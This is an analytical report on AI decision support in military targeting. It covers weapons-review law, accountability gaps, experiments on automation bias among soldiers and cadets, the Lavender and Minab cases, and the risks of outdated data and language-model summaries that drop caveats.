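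An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a similar scene. An Australian commander has 90 seconds to judge a recommendation from an ally's model, also scored at 94%, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The article says that published Australian doctrine does not yet settle what standard this commander must meet. It proposes five questions for the lawyer to ask aloud, including whether the force can show without the AI that the target is lawful, and what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds. Asking these questions can reveal within seconds that nobody in the room has the answer, but it can't produce one. The questions therefore protect civilians only if the commander is willing to refuse the recommendation, as the article reminds readers they can.

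### Whether the software needs a legal review

A commander who has thirty seconds to decide relies on checks that other people made months earlier. One of these is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

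A reviewer can approve a system with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that tells combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can pass those limits on to commanders as a checklist. For the truck, a useful condition might be that officers must not rely on the label when a tarpaulin hides most of the truck. A state that buys a system must do its own review and can't simply adopt the conclusion of the seller or another state.

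Compliance with Article 36 is poor. Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel has praised legal reviews without accepting that customary law requires them. The ICRC derives a duty to review new weapons from the Geneva Conventions themselves, which oblige states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan accepts that argument in part, but thinks the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It would apply only before a system enters service and cover only the law of war, whereas an Article 36 review begins with the first studies of a weapon and covers all international law that binds the state.

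Whether decision support software falls under Article 36 is disputed because the Protocol defines none of its key terms. Klonowska's *Article 36* attributes the uncertainty about software that is not itself a weapon to this lack of definitions. Buchan relies on a common definition of a "means of warfare" as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Under that definition, the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel need review because they help people identify targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need review. The United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", so a separate targeting platform could go without legal review for the same reason it may fall outside Directive 3000.09.

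The ICRC would extend reviews to any decision support system that forms part of the process in which a force uses a weapon. It also urges states to review all software involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. An article on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog (2022) went further and proposed reviewing "technologies of warfare" in general. The broader approaches make sense because a bad recommendation can cause deaths, just as a faulty missile can. They are also harder to limit, since a chat assistant becomes part of the targeting process when a planner first uses it to summarise intelligence, without a purchase or new version that would alert reviewers.

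Updates raise a similar problem. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes "new" when it changes materially. Modifying defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The ICRC likewise wants a fresh review whenever a force uses a system in a new way or a modification alters its function or effects. The British policy Buchan quotes is stricter as written, requiring further review after any change in use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan considers more than Article 36 requires.

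The materiality test works better for changes to a drone's airframe than for retraining a model, because engineers can predict what a lighter airframe will do. Retraining may make the software better at spotting launchers but worse at telling them from fuel tankers, even though the screen looks the same, and only testing will reveal this. A workable reading of Article 36 would therefore require testing after every retraining, and a new legal review if the results differ in ways that matter to civilians.

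### The responsibility gap

Suppose now that the review was sound, the commander checked what could be checked, and the strike still killed a farmer. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. For decision support it runs as follows:

1. The commander could not have foreseen the error, because tests had not revealed it and the software gave no usable explanation.
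2. The developers did not decide to attack the truck and knew nothing of the strike.
3. Software cannot answer for anything, since it has no legal duties and nobody can punish it.
4. People can fairly answer only for harm that they chose or could have foreseen.
5. So nobody answers for the farmer's death.

The claim about the commander is often false. The officer with 29 flagged trucks could know that most of the flags were wrong, even without knowing which 20, so attacking on the flag alone would be taking a foreseeable risk. The claim does hold for failures that no reasonable test or check would have caught. The ICRC warns that machine learning is especially prone to such failures, and that warning is a reason for a commander to seek other evidence.

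The argument fits developers better. They might be held responsible for concealing a known defect, but are unlikely to be criminally liable for a strike. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, examines whether suppliers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. The court tries individuals, not companies, and a person who aids a crime must generally have acted for the purpose of facilitating it, which would exclude an engineer who made an honest mistake.

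Many lawyers reply that command responsibility fills the gap, but it fills only part of it. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, commanders must prevent and suppress breaches by their subordinates, and may be liable if they had information that should have alerted them and failed to act. This covers a general who knows that the targeting staff approves lists without reading them. But software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a breach, so command responsibility does not apply if every person in the chain acted reasonably.

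A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and Article 91 of the Protocol requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The farmer's family would not have to prove which officer or engineer was at fault. They would still have to find a court willing to hear them and show that the attack broke the law, which is difficult if the mistake was reasonable.

Part of the gap therefore remains, but it is older than AI. In 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command attributed the attack to human and equipment failures, disciplined 16 people and concluded that it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Criminal law has always dealt poorly with unintended killing in war. Decision support could make such cases more common by spreading one decision among more people, each of whom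 has a reasonable excuse. The ICRC insists that responsibility stays with humans, but concedes that these systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. A state can reduce the problem by naming the official who accepts the software's known error rate before anyone uses it, since that official makes a choice and can foresee its consequences.

### Whether decision support protects civilians

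The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, but accepts that decision support systems may inform them. Article 57 places its duties on the people who plan and decide on an attack, and they can't meet those duties by accepting a conclusion they have no way to assess. This would remain true even if a machine could someday perform the analysis the article prescribes as well as a person.

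The ICRC's 2025 submission turns this into 16 preliminary, non-binding recommendations. Displays should let users challenge an output, and tests should include realistic civilian behaviour as well as enemy deception. Forces should review how the software performed after operations and suspend it when they find a serious fault. They should never use it for the command and control of nuclear weapons, or to feed recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

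The same submission makes a good case for the software. Some forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. AI could search public sources for signs that people still live in a district, help choose a less damaging weapon, track groups of civilians or recognise the emblem on a hospital roof. It may also spot a child whom a tired analyst might miss in the ninth hour of drone video. The duty to do everything feasible could even favour such tools, because a force that has a reliable way to detect civilians but does not use it has not done everything feasible.

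Human Rights Watch (2026), by contrast, argues that automation bias, opaque models and statistical inference erode people's capacity to apply the law, and that states may come to accept probable answers in place of legal judgment. *Deciding under algorithms*, on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, holds that the protection of civilian infrastructure depends less on technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgment. That seems right when officers use a tool carelessly, but technical performance also matters a great deal, because software that mistakes a civilian building for a barracks endangers the people inside.

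More accurate targeting software can still lead to more mistakes if a force uses the time it saves to carry out more strikes. Suppose a force carries out 10 strikes a day and picks the wrong target in 10% of them, which is one mistake a day. New software halves the error rate to 5% but also lets the force carry out 40 strikes a day. Each strike is now more likely to hit a lawful target, but the force makes two mistakes a day instead of one. Klonowska raised this concern at the 2023 panel, saying that even systems capable of lawful use could have wider effects on the level of violence. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack but do not limit the number of lawful attacks a force may make.

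## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

A force that uses software to carry out 40 strikes a day depends on its reviewers to stop the ones the software got wrong. Psychologists have long studied how well people catch the errors of automated systems in cockpits and hospitals. Several teams have now tested soldiers and cadets too, and their results vary considerably.

### Too much trust and too little

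*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that audit software, describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the habit of siding with a machine against other evidence. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an officer approves an attack on the farmer's truck because the screen says "launcher". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the planner never learned of the families at the fuel depot because the chat assistant's summary left them out.

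Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

Accepting a tool's mistake does not necessarily show that an analyst is biased. If a tool is right 95% of the time and an analyst working alone is right 70% of the time, it is sensible for the analyst to always follow the tool, even though they will be wrong in one case in twenty. Reliance becomes bias only when it goes beyond what the tool's record justifies, so judging whether an analyst was biased requires knowing how accurate the tool was and what other information the analyst had available.

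During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that should tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, so the crews' trust in the machine was partly the organisation's choice.

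In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Training crews to be more suspicious of their machines might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655.

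### Why people go along with the machine

The most obvious reason reviewers miss errors is lack of time. Checking an answer takes longer than agreeing with it, so reviewers who are short of time are more likely to agree. Workload has a similar effect even without a deadline, because an analyst watching four video feeds has little attention left to question any one of them. Accepting a ready-made answer is also a mental shortcut, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls people's preference for such shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias.

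Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgement. An analyst who reads "launcher, 94%" before looking at a picture will probably look for a launcher in it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the software 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake, and the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

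Officers may also have personal reasons not to overrule the machine. An officer who rejects a name has to explain why and will look bad if the person turns out to be a fighter, while one who approves it can share the blame with the software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the fear that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, which should make officers hesitate to approve a strike unless their unit measures success by the number of targets it hits.

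Reviewers are more likely to miss a system's errors when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen the software identify 200 trucks correctly has little reason to check the next one closely.

### What the experiments found

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its own answer, after which participants chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could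 make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random.

When the robot contradicted them, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). They reversed their decisions on whether to kill at similar rates. Accuracy fell from 72% for initial answers to 54% after a contradiction in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance, in the second.

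This set-up encouraged people to defer to the machine. They had to rely on a fading memory, rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and never learned whether they had been right. The participants were a university sample and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. But participants took the task seriously, and were more reluctant to change a label from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

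Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time.

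How often people changed their answers on AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge.

The falling part of that curve is based on few people, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching is also a poor measure of bias, because it counts people who followed good advice. In untimed practice rounds, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

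Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. The estimated rates when the advice was wrong were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

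The same study probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust by far the larger problem. But only about half the trials offered correct advice, so people would have had to reject nine in ten good suggestions. The number of reported rejections also roughly matches the total number of AI trials in the easier rounds, including those where the advice agreed with the respondent's first answer. The reported rejections therefore probably include many cases where people kept an answer that the software had confirmed.

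In a study in Australia, software labels had no significant effect on whether officer cadets made the right decision to shoot or hold fire. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes how 54 cadets, and later another 27, played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of a person producing a weapon, a camera or a phone, with on-screen labels that were right, wrong or missing. The second group saw blurred footage and made the correct decision 69% of the time, against 78% for the first, but the labels had no significant effect in either group. The object in the person's hands had a much larger effect. In one set of clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when the person held an oddly shaped camera. With so few participants,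 the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

The largest of these experiments with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. It tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

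This is good evidence that these participants did not trust software more than they trusted colleagues, but weaker evidence that they would catch the software's errors. Someone who approves fewer AI recommendations, whether or not they are correct, is like the officer who rejects 20 names at random, which shortens the list without making it more accurate. To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers have to plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers find.

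Advice can also shift judgements that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command simulation with either a humanoid robot or a human as their assistant. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the assistant recommended the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When it next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the cadets may have changed their answers because they faced the same question again. The result still matters for proportionality, where an officer has to decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

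None of these experiments tested whether people notice what a language model leaves out of a summary, although summarising is an everyday use of military chat assistants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that conversational, complex answers make over-reliance harder to measure. A summary of 30 reports is harder to judge right or wrong than a label on a truck, because every sentence can be accurate while the summary omits the report that matters. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent AI help felt they understood a subject but learned the least.

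Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military AI system will not always apply to another, and these results support this. People seem to defer to the machine most when they have the least evidence of their own. Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a half-second glimpse, and they usually deferred. The West Point cadets had a guide to check against and seldom deferred, and the Australian cadets mostly trusted what they saw themselves. A reviewer who knows a person only as a name, a photograph and a score is closer to Holbrook's participants than to either group of cadets.

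### Lavender

The best-known wartime case is heavily disputed. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using the Lavender system to mark people in Gaza for assassination. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source calls the human role a "rubber stamp" and describes spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was male. According to the report, the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

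Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks, according to a sentence from *Black Box Warfare* quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could review the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 errors.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). A spokesman quoted by SpaceWar said that analysts must do an independent analysis, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every intelligence target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early accounts of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong.

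Outsiders can't settle whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors, because the officers are anonymous and the military's reply mostly describes its rules. Those rules require independent analysis, but they don't show how much time analysts had for it.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, automation bias may be the wrong name for much of what they describe. According to the same report, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had selected a name. Officers may have skipped that check because it wasn't required, not because they trusted the machine too much. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the way the IDF used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. A better interface would not fix that, because commanders decided what share of errors to tolerate.

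### What a reviewer leaves behind

A 10% error rate can mean that a classifier gets 10% of all people wrong, or that 10% of the people it flags are wrongly flagged. Suppose one scans 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants, and classifies 90% of each group correctly. It flags 45 combatants and 95 civilians, so 68% of the people it flags are civilians. The officers' figure for Lavender seems to describe the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. To get that share down to 10% here, the classifier could flag only 5 civilians, so it would have to classify about 99.5% of civilians correctly.

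A reviewer who catches half the errors and never rejects a real combatant would leave about 48 civilians on the list with the 45 combatants, so slightly more than half of the people approved for attack would still be civilians. The reviewer would have to catch 90 of the 95 errors to bring civilians down to a tenth of the list. Many of the errors will be hard to spot, because the information that led the software to classify a civilian as a fighter may also mislead a person reading the same file.

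Reviewers have less time for each flag as the number of flags grows. The table assumes that the force has ten hours of reviewer time a day and that combatants remain 5% of the people scanned.

| People scanned in a day | People flagged | Seconds per review | Civilians left if reviewers catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 257 | about 48 |
| 5,000 | 700 | 51 | about 238 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 26 | 475 |
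| 13,000 | 1,820 | 20 | about 618 |

The last column is based on the generous assumption that a reviewer catches the same share of errors in 20 seconds as in four minutes. If that share falls to a quarter at 20 seconds, 926 civilians stay on the list.

Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and a system that produces 50 a day. If analysts had spent eight hours on each of the 100, the same total hours would allow just over two and a half minutes for each target the system produced in a year. Staff numbers may also fall. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that, using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Much of what the 2,000 did was probably drudgery, but any of them might have noticed a mistake.

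### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking people to form a view before they see the machine's answer has some experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues cite a successful test of such measures, though the task was planning healthy meals. In their own experiments, however, every participant gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. People are likely to keep their first view only if they have evidence for it, so a force that adopts this remedy has to give reviewers the underlying reports and time to read them. The remedy also helps only with people the software has flagged, because nobody opens a file on those it missed.

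Showing uncertainty works for some users. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Explanations are riskier because, according to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a link to the original image lets an analyst check the label "launcher", whereas a sentence saying that the vehicle's shape matches known launchers mostly makes the label sound more convincing. The Israeli experiment found that explanatory features reduced distrust and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but higher approval of strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes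 are lawful.

The case for limiting volume rests on arithmetic and legal theory, not experiments. A cap of 140 flags a day would keep each review in the table at about four minutes. It would also limit the number of errors even if longer reviews were no better, which the pathology experiment suggests is possible. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored a legal version, in which the law could presume a software-assisted strike unlawful when civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

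Training probably helps, but the West Point study doesn't show how much. Its cadets had more training than the public, but they also volunteered for the survey, scored 77% in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, and took part three years later, when chatbots were commonplace. The statistical adjustment accounts for only some of these differences. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, a short introductory course could do harm by teaching people enough to trust the tool but not enough to question it. Better training would cover how the software typically fails. A force could also insert known errors into the daily queue, which would keep reviewers alert and show what share of errors they catch.

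Some procedures already include a second reviewer. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli intelligence rules require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised officer to approve it. A second review helps only if the reviewer actually examines the target. If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, about 24 of the 95 wrongly flagged civilians remain, making up about a third of the final list. If the second reviewer relies on the first one's approval, 48 remain. Neither will catch an error caused by out-of-date target data if both see the same old entry. Two reviews also take twice the staff time, so without more people each reviewer gets half as long.

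All of these measures assume that reviewers have the skill to disagree with the machine, and that skill may fade. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who rely on AI may gradually become less able to check it, and argues that hospitals must maintain their expertise even as software handles more of the cases. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found a related problem in experiments. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. The Australian Army Research Centre cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard choices to software lose practice in making them.

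No one knows how quickly this might happen to military analysts. As a precaution, they could work through some files without the software, which would preserve their skills and show how accurate they are unaided. But this would use time the software was supposed to save, and a cell of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 has little to spare.

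## Whether the data behind a recommendation is sound

Even a skilled analyst with plenty of time can approve a bad strike if the information in the file is wrong. Suppose the file shows a building labeled "barracks", a photograph of its roof and a note that three reports agree. The analyst reads all of it, finds no contradiction and approves the target. But the building became a clinic seven years ago, and nothing in the file shows that. An analyst who reads carefully can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but can't tell that the evidence is false without something else to compare it with.

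### What makes data unsound

Data is accurate if it correctly describes the world at the time it refers to. Two swapped digits in a grid reference can misplace a target by several kilometres, and a tanker mislabelled as a rocket launcher in training data can lead a model to confuse the two.

Data is current if it still describes the world. Suppose that 2% of the buildings on a target list change use each year. If analysts last checked the list a year ago, about 20 of every 1,000 entries are out of date. If they last checked it ten years ago, about 183 are. Many of those changes won't matter, such as a barracks becoming an ammunition store, but some of the buildings will have become schools or clinics.

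Provenance is the history of a piece of data, including who gathered it, how and when, and who has altered it since. It is hard to preserve in decision support systems because they combine so much data. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention communications, biometric data, audio signals and satellite imagery among the inputs. An officer who sees a marker on a map may not know that it rests on a single informant.

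Data is representative if it resembles the conditions in which a force will use the system. Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. If a quarter of the test images came from bad conditions and the system scored 30% on them, it must have scored 70% on the rest to average 60%. In a rainy season when three-quarters of the images were poor, the same software would average 40%. Maven may well have improved since 2024, but any accuracy figure depends on the mix of images tested.

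Drift is a change in the world or the incoming data that makes a system less accurate than it was in testing. If a model learned to recognise vehicles in the open, its accuracy will fall once the enemy starts to camouflage them. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets for that reason. Drift can affect every image the system processes, unlike an out-of-date record about one building.

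### From an old record to an approved strike

In 2016 an analyst correctly records Building 14, on the edge of a base, as a barracks. The troops leave in 2019 and the town opens a clinic there. In 2025 the analyst's military copies its old records into a new target database, and a year later it goes to war.

| Step | What happens | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | The 2016 entry stays on file with no date for another look | A review date, and a way for anyone who notices a change to flag the entry |
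| Target database | The transfer stamps the entry "2025", so a nine-year-old observation looks new | A separate field for the date of last observation, which a transfer cannot overwrite |
| Ranking | A model puts the building near the top because it is close to a headquarters and three reports agree, though two of them copied the first | A count of independent sources, and a rule that holds back any site without recent imagery |
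| Summary | A language model writes "barracks, confirmed by three reports" and omits the year 2016 | A form that requires the date, and a link to the original report |
| Approval | An officer reads a consistent file and approves the strike | Asking when anyone last looked at the building, and waiting for the answer |

An outdated observation is easiest to catch at the start, when its date is still attached. By the last step, the file no longer shows the date, so the officer has to suspect the problem without being able to see it there. The model's ranking makes the old record more dangerous by moving a forgotten entry to the top of a list that people are about to act on.

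### The school at Minab

A similar error seems to have led to the worst known case of civilian harm by US forces in the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. Boothby (2026) notes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the school had once been part of the adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

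A preliminary US military investigation found that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which a US official and a person familiar with the targeting said the initial inquiry pointed to a US strike.

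The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. That fits the outdated-data account, in which officers aimed at the building but were wrong about what it was. It doesn't show that they knew it was a school. The mission nevertheless found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

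Journalists have described several missed chances to prevent the strike. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not communicate with each other. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information placed a school there. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

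In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Semafor had earlier reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. An alert about the age of the intelligence would have given them a reason. Both accounts could be true if the people who dismissed the alerts were not the people who approved the strike.

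Urgency is a weak excuse for not checking this kind of target, because a school cannot move and the United States helped choose the day the war began. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If it took half an hour to compare old and new images of each site, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in ten hours each before the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which seems right on the reported facts.

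Those facts still come largely from anonymous sources. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings or announced a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to release them. The Trump administration had not directly accepted responsibility when the UN mission reported in September.

### What is known of AI's part

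*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. This is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's statement in June that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI". Bloomberg's sources said that military records still described the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended, and that some Central Command personnel trusted those recommendations too much.

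Other officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more likely, as Gizmodo reported. The two accounts are compatible. The record was wrong before any software used it, but Maven may still have passed the error on in a form that people found convincing.

Some early commentary blamed Anthropic's model Claude. Defense One (2026) objected that Claude was only one part of the Maven system. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this establishes whether Claude processed the entry for the school. It is also unclear whether any model ranked the site or the platform merely displayed an existing entry, and what the approving officer saw. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but his assessment doesn't establish what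 information that person had.

It is also unclear whether a process without AI would have spared the school. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with earlier US mistakes in Afghanistan, including a 2021 strike on misidentified people that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. But Maven clearly sped up targeting. Bloomberg reported that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which leaves less time to correct an old entry.

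Better software might help with this problem, since computers can compare two satellite images or connect a note to a target file. Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). But there is little evidence so far that AI targeting tools protect civilians by themselves. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early US experiments with military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm.

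### Errors that a summary adds

A language model can also introduce errors even when the data is sound. It writes text that is likely to follow from what came before, and a reference to a document has a predictable form, with an office, a number and a date. The model can therefore produce a convincing reference to a report that doesn't exist. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this problem by supplying real documents, but the model may still cite a real document that doesn't support the claim.

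*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval and found that they gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their answers, between 17% and 33% of the time. AI summaries also often lose caveats. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten models and found that they were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to make a finding sound broader than it was. Asking the models for accuracy did not reliably help. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested military documents, so their rates don't carry over to GenAI.mil or Maven.

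A missing caveat is harder to catch than an invented reference, which is fairly easy to find by searching for the report. Suppose an intelligence report reads "one untested source believes fighters may have used the gym in March", and the summary reads "fighters used the gym in March". The reference is real and the date is right, so only someone who opens the original will notice that the summary left out the doubt. Even if only 5% of summaries omit an important caveat, an officer who reads 40 of them will see two such omissions on average, and has an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

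The published accounts of Minab do not list a machine-written summary as a cause, but the risk is easy to see in ordinary staff work. When GenAI.mil saves staff hours on a report to Congress, somebody might otherwise have used those hours to read the sources. A force could measure its own error rate by having analysts compare a few hundred summaries with the originals and count the missing dates, doubts and source ratings.

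### Data governance as part of responsible AI

Rules for military AI have mostly concerned the model, the weapon and the operator. In *Bytes and Battles*, Afina and Grand-Clément (2024) argue that these rules should also cover data, because AI systems depend on it in training, testing and use. They find the subject "severely underexplored" in military discussions and note that the UN data governance initiatives they review do not focus on military uses.

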